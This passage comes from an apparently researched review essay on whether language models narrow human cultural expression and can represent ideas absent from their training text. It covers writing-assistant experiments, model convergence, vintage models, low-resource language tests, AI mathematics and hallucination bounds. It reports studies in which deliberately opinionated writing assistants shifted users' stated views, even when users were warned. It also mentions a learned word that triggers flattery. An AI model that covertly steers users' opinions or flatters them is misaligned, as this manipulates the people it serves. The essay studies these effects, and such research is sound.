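They also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the embedding. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided essays to 83.5% on aided ones. On the emails alone, which gave people little reason to mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the aided emails, so the program could barely tell the two groups apart.

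The essays suggest what might be lost. One Indian who wrote unaided about the festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with suggestions, also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but ended with family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth". Different people wrote the two essays, so the contrast is only an illustration.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that the suggestions changed the text, but weaker evidence that they made it specifically more Western. On average, the model wrote 53% of an Indian participant's essay and 42% of an American's, and heavier use alone could explain why the Indians' writing changed more. The significance tests for similarity also overstate the certainty of those results, because they treated thousands of pairs of essays from only 118 people as independent.

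The evidence on which subjects people chose is weaker still. An Indian public figure was the choice of 13 of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions and 16 of the 36 who had them, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone's beliefs changed, and a participant could accept "pizza" to finish sooner while still preferring biryani.

### From text to belief

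Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and whether felons should be able to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions moved almost half a point on a five-point scale towards the model's position, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning people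 about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

These experiments provide causal evidence that a writing assistant can change opinions, at least for a short time. But the researchers deliberately made the assistants take sides, so applying the results to cultural defaults is an inference. An ordinary model's cultural lean may be milder and less consistent, so it might have a much smaller effect, or a small effect that builds up over years of use.

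*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how framings might spread even among people who think critically. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study compares this to how news organisations influence which issues the public considers important. Someone writing to a council about a dam might agree with every suggestion about cost and electricity, and never consider whether people have duties to the river. The study's design was not strictly causal, and its assistant was opinionated.

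### How alike are different models' answers?

If models differed widely, people who used different ones would not necessarily converge. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times, and the paper reports detailed results for 25 models. The average cosine similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

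*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the convergence. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a baseline of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, so a real effect remains, but it is smaller than it first seemed.

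Neither team has a human baseline. The river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so just as often. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

They also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

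Similar wording matters less if the answers contain different information. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore measured the variety of factual claims. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts per topic, and had software split the answers into 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning. Their score was

diversity = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

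where p is the share of claims in each group. Four claims that appear equally often score 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is only about 1.2.

GPT-5 scored highest of the models, with an average of 2,621. The top 40 Google results scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, and the method probably understates the gap. Model scores had mostly risen over the previous three years, except in the Qwen family. Letting a model draw on web pages also raised its score. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones.

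Wright and colleagues connect this gap to the risk of "knowledge collapse", Peterson's term for a narrowing of the range of ideas people can reach as they increasingly rely on models for access to human knowledge. But they measured models' answers, not what people know. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask about it in 200 ways, so the 18.7% doesn't describe one user's loss. A false claim can also raise the score, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

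They also matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia in English and in each country's language. The models reflected significantly more of the English version for five countries and significantly more of the local version for none. The prompts were in English, so the results show what an English-speaking user would learn about another country, but not what its own people would learn by asking in their own language.

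### Changes in speech and published writing

Field studies can show whether habits spread beyond an experiment. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", in about 825,000 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

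Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate. It later fell to 15% below the estimate, as newer models became available and the word became known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common than estimated. Other events could have affected particular words, but 28 of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most became more frequent, so coincidence is a poor explanation.

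Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Chatbots can therefore change the words people choose, at least briefly. But adopting a synonym doesn't show that a person's views have changed, and the history of "delve" suggests that people can drop a habit once they notice it.

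Evidence from writing is mixed. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found weaker traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts written after language models became common. The traces weakened further when the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts. That result is an upper limit on the effect of ordinary use, because most authors don't have a model rewrite everything.

*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier finding that language models had narrowed conservative speech more than progressive speech. The narrowing disappeared across six million comments under a measure that did not depend on comment length. An effect may still exist elsewhere, but a poor measure can easily produce a false one.

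None of these studies shows a community losing a framing it once had. Such a loss remains an inference from experiments on individuals and from changes in vocabulary.

### When shared concepts fail people

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical, or interpretive, injustice helps explain why such a loss would be a moral problem. People suffer this injustice when they are unfairly disadvantaged in making sense of their own experience because their group has had too little say in shaping society's shared concepts. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly harassed her. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so Wood struggled to explain to an official what had happened.

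*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases in which a model lacks the cultural understanding to portray people's experiences properly. Its example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney in which Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and others all have the same broad American smile.

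The term "access injustice" refers to cases in which people get unequal information because of who they are. For example, when researchers asked GPT-3.5 about a Turkish airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

Both examples describe real faults, but neither includes anyone who, like Wood, could not understand or explain their own experience. The smiles misrepresent people, and the death tolls are a problem of information rather than missing concepts. To show hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense, researchers would need evidence that relying on models left people less able to understand or communicate what had happened to them.

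The Whanganui case suggests another form this narrowing could take. The iwi had the concepts they needed, but the courts made them present their claim as one of ownership. *Hermeneutical Injustice, Distortion and Conceptual Aptness* argues that hermeneutical injustice doesn't always come from a missing concept. A model could plausibly repeat the courts' mistake if officials used it to summarise Māori submissions and it turned kinship with a river into an interest in property, though this is not a documented case.

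### Could models widen access instead?

Models may also help people find and express ideas that they previously could not. Someone in Brazil could ask in Portuguese what *mouri* means, and a speaker of a minority language could get help with an official letter. Kay and colleagues themselves suggest that generative AI could help create shared concepts for marginalised experiences. Even in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions cut Indian participants' writing time by 35%, which benefits people writing in a second language.

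This argument also has a causal gap, because the experiments above didn't test whether people who use models encounter more traditions than they otherwise would. The benefit depends on how well the model handles the language and whether the user knows what to ask for.

Defenders can add that print, broadcasting and the internet also changed how people speak and think. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) replies that language models have a wider reach and act directly on language, perspectives and reasoning, though it accepts that much about their effects is still unknown. The comparison with earlier media doesn't settle the matter, since their effects may have been harmful too.

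Whether a model narrows what its users think depends largely on what it replaces. A student who would otherwise have read one encyclopedia article about the Whanganui River may lose nothing by asking a model, and may ask more questions. A young member of the iwi who asks a model instead of an elder could lose a great deal, including knowledge that nobody has written down.

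## Can a model use a language or an idea that was absent from its training text?

A model can't learn unwritten knowledge from its training text. Somebody could still explain it in a prompt, and a model might conceivably work some of it out unaided. A model could have one of these abilities without the other. To test either, researchers need a language or idea that was absent, or nearly absent, from the training text. Some use languages that barely exist online, or invent new ones. Others train models only on old text.

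### Learning a language from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and the web contains almost none of it. For *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. They put parts of this material into prompts and asked models to translate new sentences. They scored the results with chrF, which compares short runs of characters with those in a reference translation:

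chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

P is the share of runs in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that the model reproduced. If P is 0.5 and R is 0.4, the score is 0.42, usually written as 42. Partly correct words raise the score, but it doesn't measure meaning directly.

The best models scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. One of the researchers, who learned Kalamang from the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. A year later, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person had. A single learner is a weak human baseline, but these results are good evidence that a model can start using a language that barely appeared in its training text.

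In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's translated example sentences from its explanations and found that almost all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. This suggests that the model was not mainly learning the rules and applying them, as a student might. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A conventional translation model that they fine-tuned did about as well as a large language model with the grammar book. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

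An invented language gives a cleaner test because nobody can have written in it before. Liu, Chen and colleagues designed one called Camlang for *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (2025). They gave people and models a grammar book and a dictionary, then asked them multiple-choice questions in Camlang about everyday common sense. People answered 87% correctly. GPT-5 scored 98% on the questions in English but only 47% in Camlang, and many of its correct answers seemed to come from matching individual words rather than working out the grammar. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and newer models may do much better. Still, the result shows that a model that reasons well about a subject in English can lose much of that ability when it has to learn a new language from a prompt.

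The Kalamang results suggest explaining a worldview to a model with worked cases as well as principles. A prompt about the Whanganui River might describe how elders settled particular disputes, as well as stating that each river has its own *mouri*. This is a guess, because translation is much easier in one respect. A model can match a Kalamang sentence about fishing to an English one piece by piece, but no parallel text exists for deciding whether restoring one river makes up for damming another.

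### A new word for an existing ability

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught models new words. For each invented word, they added a vector to the model's existing token vectors. They adjusted only the new vector, leaving the model's existing weights unchanged, until requests containing the word produced a certain kind of answer. They used examples to teach words for flattery, wrong answers and answers of a certain length, among other things.

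The models could then describe in ordinary English what the new words meant. To test a description, the researchers substituted it for the word in a prompt and measured whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions passed this test even though people could see no connection between them and the behaviour.

The model probably hasn't learned a new concept, even though it appears to have, because its weights are frozen and only one input vector changes. It must already be able to produce the behaviour, and the new word gives users a way to ask for it. The steering vectors that Veselovsky and colleagues used to bring out local knowledge worked in much the same way. A word for *mouri* taught by changing an input vector could bring together associations the model already has, but it couldn't add knowledge that the weights don't contain.

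### Training a model on old text

To test whether a model can reach an idea on its own, researchers need to know that its training text predates the idea. Developers build vintage language models for this purpose, training them from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. Asai and colleagues found that telling a modern model to forget later events is not a good substitute.

Talkie, which wrote rather poor period prose in *Chronologic*, is the best known of these models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States.

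All of this text began on paper, and scanning introduces errors. In controlled tests, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised that figure to about 70%. Newer AI-based transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

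The developers then have to turn the base model into something that can hold a conversation, but ready-made training examples are full of modern assumptions. Levine and colleagues made their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this made the model's behaviour less true to the period; an earlier, smaller version began answering in listicles.

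In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule for their model, TypewriterLM. They accepted an example answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", came from a passage written before 1914, though Claude still wrote some of the questions.

### How later text leaks in

Later text can enter a historical training set when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a document, or when a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes to an old book. TypewriterLM gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to another fault in the records, which sometimes dated journals and other series by the year the series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. Talkie's developers trained a program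 to detect anachronisms, but talkie can still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking five vintage models about 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't in the question. The table shows the results for the conversational versions of talkie and TypewriterLM and for three smaller models.

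| Model | Text ends | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events answered correctly | Later events answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

These leakage rates are low, but for the weakest models they are weak evidence against leakage. TimeCapsule recalled hardly anything about the period it was trained on, so it would probably have failed to recall leaked events too. For talkie, 0.9% is about nine events, none of which it dated correctly. The test also covers events rather than ideas, so it could miss a leaked explanation of a later scientific theory. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in too, which would be harder to detect.

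Vintage models remain small. Levine's team hoped to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but that September *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models. The paper's experiment with talkie centered on a structured task rather than free conversation, partly because talkie loses coherence in long conversations more easily than leading modern models do.

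### Python programs from a model of 1930

Levine's team trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, using the same model design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite everyday reasoning questions in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The rewriting may have changed the difficulty slightly, but that wouldn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. A test written in one period's language can evidently underrate a model trained on another's, and a test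 written for one culture may likewise underrate a model trained on text from another.

Computer programming gives a stricter test, since no programming language resembling Python existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues put a few Python functions into the prompt as examples, then asked vintage models to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct. The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins, though larger ones did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

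The most interesting success was with a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. If x is the letter's position, counting from zero, the function calculates

y = (x + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means starting again from A after Z. The model had to write the function that decodes the message, and correctly produced

x = (y − 5) mod 26

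This required changing one character, a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts the model could also have found the right edit by chance, because few other small changes to that line would produce a working program. The idea was also not new in 1930, since people had used ciphers of this kind since antiquity. The result is evidence that a model can apply an old idea in an unfamiliar notation after seeing examples, but not that it could have invented programming.

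### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis regards this as a test of artificial general intelligence.

Michael Hla tested this on a small scale with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the experiment in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a report in *Nature*. Hla described physical phenomena in the prompt, hoping the model would produce ideas from quantum mechanics and relativity. One phenomenon was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light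 carries energy in separate packets.

One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but the model didn't develop it further. It usually failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics but didn't connect the phenomena correctly.

Even the good answer may owe more to old physics than it seems to. In 1897, George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Nineteenth-century readers also knew Newton's theory that light consists of particles. A model could repeat a phrase from either source without having the new idea that light comes in packets whose energy depends on its frequency. To tell the difference, a tester would need to ask what follows from the pulses, for example why brighter red light doesn't make the electrons come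 out faster.

Hla's prompts also included a version of the elevator thought experiment. A person in a closed elevator cannot tell whether they feel gravity or the elevator's acceleration, and this was one of the main ideas that led Einstein to general relativity. A model that drew the right conclusion would have shown a real ability to follow the argument from a supplied starting point, but this is different from the ability in Hassabis's proposal.

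Luo and colleagues, who tested Hla's model under the name GPT-1900, note that its conversational training used answers a modern model had written freely. Those answers could have introduced modern ways of explaining physics even if the pretraining text contained none. A modern model used as a judge may also read a later theory into a vague sentence, as a human reader might.

Failure in these tests is hard to interpret. GPT-1900 has about 3 billion parameters and scored 36.7% on grade-school science questions, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, so it is too weak to show what language models in general can do. There is also no suitable human baseline. Thousands of physicists had access to the same publications as Einstein in 1911, and only he arrived at general relativity, so a model that failed after training on that text would have done no worse than the rest of them.

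Success would also need careful interpretation. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and begun to connect gravity with acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model might reach general relativity by combining these ideas, and whether that counted as a new combination or a new framework would depend partly on how those terms were defined.

### The computer as a diseased lung

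In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875, most of them British, and gave it words for things that did not yet exist. They argue that the model interprets such words using the concepts of its period, which they call "ontological repair". In their best-known example, it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

The model's actual output was "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus". Grigorian and Yaghoobian suggest that the model moved from computers to calculation, then to medical statistics, and then to lungs and disease, but they have no direct evidence for these steps. Medical works made up 7% of the documents, and the output reads like a sentence from one of them. A weak model that gets little information from a prompt might produce such a sentence whatever word it was given.

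A simple control would be to give the model many invented words and count how often diseased lungs appear. If "computer" leads to medicine much more often than meaningless words do, the interpretation becomes more plausible. Luo and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, since TimeCapsule chose the right ending to everyday situations 25.9% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Such a model is unlikely to have reasoned through four concepts.

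The paper's evidence about familiar words is more useful. In TimeCapsule, the vector for "progress" is close to those for "dominion", "conquest" and "empire", while in BERT, an older model trained on modern text, it is closer to "improvement" and "invention". The two models differ in design as well as training text, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. Still, we would expect this kind of difference if a model absorbs the usual associations of the people who wrote its text. This evidence concerns concepts those people had, whereas the lung example was supposed to show what happens at the limits of their concepts.

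Restricting a model's training text doesn't necessarily make it better at representing the past, either. Grigorian and Yaghoobian used perplexity to measure how well models predicted Victorian prose that they had held back from training. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave each token, so lower scores are better. TimeCapsule scored 37.59, and Mistral 7B, a large modern model, scored 16.50. The comparison is imperfect because the models divide text into tokens differently, and Mistral may have trained on some of the same Victorian books. But Mistral had clearly learned a great deal about Victorian writing as part of its broader training, much as the modern models in *Chronologic* had.

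### What frontier models did in mathematics

The largest models of 2026 are far more capable than any vintage model, but their training text includes much of what people have published, so it is hard to prove that an idea they produce is new. Research mathematics is one of the few fields where this is possible, because if a problem was open when a model solved it, there was no correct solution to copy.

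The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that every point where the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, has real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes below a given size can be from its expected value.

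On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised form of it. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks at the University of Waterloo the next day. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

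The proof was one of several successes. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Such results show that models can do more than repeat their training text, but a new theorem doesn't have to contain a new concept. A proof might apply known methods in an order that nobody had tried, or it might depend on a new object or definition that changes how mathematicians see the problem. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show which kind it is. Its reliance on standard axioms doesn't either, because mathematicians usually build new concepts from the same axioms.

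Rubinstein has begun to write out the proof in the ordinary language of number theory, with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two supporting estimates. He proves the estimates from published theorems and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements, which the draft does not yet prove.

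The proof draws heavily on existing mathematics, as almost any human proof would. If it contains a major new concept, that concept is most likely in the construction behind the main inequality, which the draft did not yet fully explain. It is too early to conclude either that Claude only recombined known methods or that it found a new way of thinking about primes.

In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers this a genuine conceptual advance. Mullainathan thinks the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute-force search. He adds that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, which differs from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

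Erdős problems may suit AI unusually well. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes mathematicians studying what makes these problems distinctive, in order to judge how AI might change the rest of mathematics. In djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the human results from the past decade. This doesn't support the suspicion that models are mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without much new theory.

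*What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) calls the recent results a real achievement, but notes that humans gave the models both the problems and the history of work on them. This is true, and in the Riemann case the mathematician Levent Alpöge also guided the approach, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

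But most human mathematicians also work on problems posed by others, using methods they were taught, and people don't usually deny them credit for new ideas because of that. OpenAI also gave its model much less guidance for the large collection of results it released in October. According to Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI", the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Frank's point has more force against the claim that models can decide which questions are worth asking, because solving a problem from 1859 doesn't show that a model would have posed it.

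### New facts, new combinations and new frameworks

A model cannot deduce facts that depend on what particular people happened to do or say, such as the Kalamang word for a fish or a story that Ned Tapa's people tell only within their own tribal areas. The Kalamang tests are strong evidence that a model can use such facts once somebody supplies them.

History is slightly more predictable than vocabulary, and vintage models make it possible to measure by how much. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events and calculated

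surprise = −(sum of log₂ p over the tokens) / (length of the text in bytes)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token. Surprise increased after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. TypewriterLM showed a similar rise around its own cutoff, while a modern Llama model did not. A model without the later text therefore gets worse at anticipating events, as one would expect, and a newly supplied description is the only dependable remedy.

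The mathematical results are better evidence about new combinations than anything from the vintage models, because they show that a capable model can connect known ideas in ways that experts had missed for decades. It would be surprising if this ability were limited to mathematics, so current models can probably represent a worldview whose parts all appear in the training text, but never together. A model that has learned both Rāwiri's account of the river and how insurers price floods should be able to say something new about insurance for people who regard the river as kin.

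Whether the answer would be faithful is less certain. A mathematician can try a thousand proofs and discard the bad ones because the proof checker Lean rejects them, and a proof that passes is correct. No comparable check exists for worldviews, so no program would flag an error if a model combined the two accounts by treating kinship as a sentimental value to add to the price of a house.

The evidence on whether models can produce new frameworks is weaker, both for and against. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are structurally unable to jump to new axioms, and some experiments fit his view. Zhang Jiaxin describes one in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model trained on orbits several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. They hoped it would arrive at the law of gravity, but it produced a different wrong law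 for each system. However, this was a specialised model, so its failure is poor evidence about systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Mullainathan's judgement of the Erdős result suggests that the boundary may be gradual. If a model can introduce small abstractions to solve a problem, more capable models might introduce larger ones, or larger ones might require an ability that solving set problems doesn't develop. A frontier-sized vintage model would be the best way to find out, but there may not be enough old text to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed Hassabis's test, nobody could tell whether language models in general can't pass it or this one was too weak.

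## Does learning from a fixed body of text limit what a model can represent?

Vintage models are still too small to show whether a fixed body of text limits what a model can represent, so some researchers have turned to argument instead. Several hold that a system trained to predict existing text can never produce a truly new idea, at any size. Critics reply that this misdescribes how models learn or where new ideas come from.

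Both sides should accept that a standard language model gives every possible sentence a probability above zero. In its last step, the model turns a score z for each token into a probability:

p = exp(z) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

However low the score, exp(z) is positive. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Even a word that never appeared in the training text is within reach, because the model can spell it out from smaller pieces. (Some software discards very unlikely tokens, but users can turn that off.)

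A nonzero chance of producing a text is little evidence that a model can represent the worldview the text expresses. A program that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives every 20-token sentence a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. It could in principle produce Rāwiri's account of the river without representing the Whanganui view, since it is just as likely to produce any particular piece of nonsense of the same length.

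Comparing the probabilities a model gives to different sentences is a way to judge how well it represents a worldview. When it answers from the Whanganui view, it should give a higher probability to refusing to swap one river for another than to accepting. It should do equally well on problems that its training text never posed, so the test should measure how much probability it can put on correct statements absent from that text.

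### Truths that the text left out

Statisticians can estimate a sample's missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact from the same source will be one that the sample does not contain. If a training text mentions facts 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of facts that appear only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere in the other 999 is 0.2, because 200 of the mentions state a fact that appears only once. The next fact from the same source should therefore have about a 0.2 chance of being new.

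In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) use this estimate to explain why models make things up. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from any rule, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A calibrated model produces such statements about as often as they occur in real text, so it gives roughly the right total probability to facts it has not seen. But it can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and there are vastly more falsehoods, so nearly all of that probability goes to them.

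Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents, each with at most one fact. With 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, which cancels the whole 0.2 and leaves no guarantee. With a million documents and the same share of single mentions, it shrinks to 0.007. If there are ten million plausible falsehoods for every truth, a perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate at least 19% of the time.

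The proof assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that every unseen statement is, on average, equally likely to be true. It doesn't apply to systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a learner can work those out from a rule. The proof also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and Vempala point out that post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less well calibrated.

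Much of a worldview is not arbitrary in their sense. An ancestor's name is arbitrary, but whether restoring one river can make up for damming another can be inferred, at least partly, from Rāwiri's account. The theorem gives no reason why a model should fail on questions that can be answered by inference.

The estimate also covers only further text from the same sources. Knowledge that Whanganui Iwi never write down has no chance of appearing in the next document, so it adds nothing to the missing mass. A training text could therefore have a missing mass close to zero and still lack an entire oral tradition.

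### From hallucination to discovery

A discovery also has to be a statement that the training text doesn't contain. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never make one, because the training text gives no reason to favor an unseen truth over an unseen falsehood. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption for a small set of statements they call the frontier. The training text makes these more plausible than random guesses but doesn't settle whether they are true.

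If every statement on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among the model's frontier statements must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, if α is 0.1 and β is 0.25, the model makes between three and nine hallucinations for every discovery, so it can't make discoveries without also hallucinating.

Leaving out the error terms, they also show that

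α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ probability of a discovery ≤ β × μ

where μ is the share of facts seen once and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ at 0.2, ρ at 0.5 and the same α and β, between 1% and 5% of the model's statements would be discoveries. Facts that appear only once, which looked like a source of error, also indicate how much room there is for discovery. In practice α and β are hard to estimate, so the formula is more useful for predicting a trend than for predicting a number.

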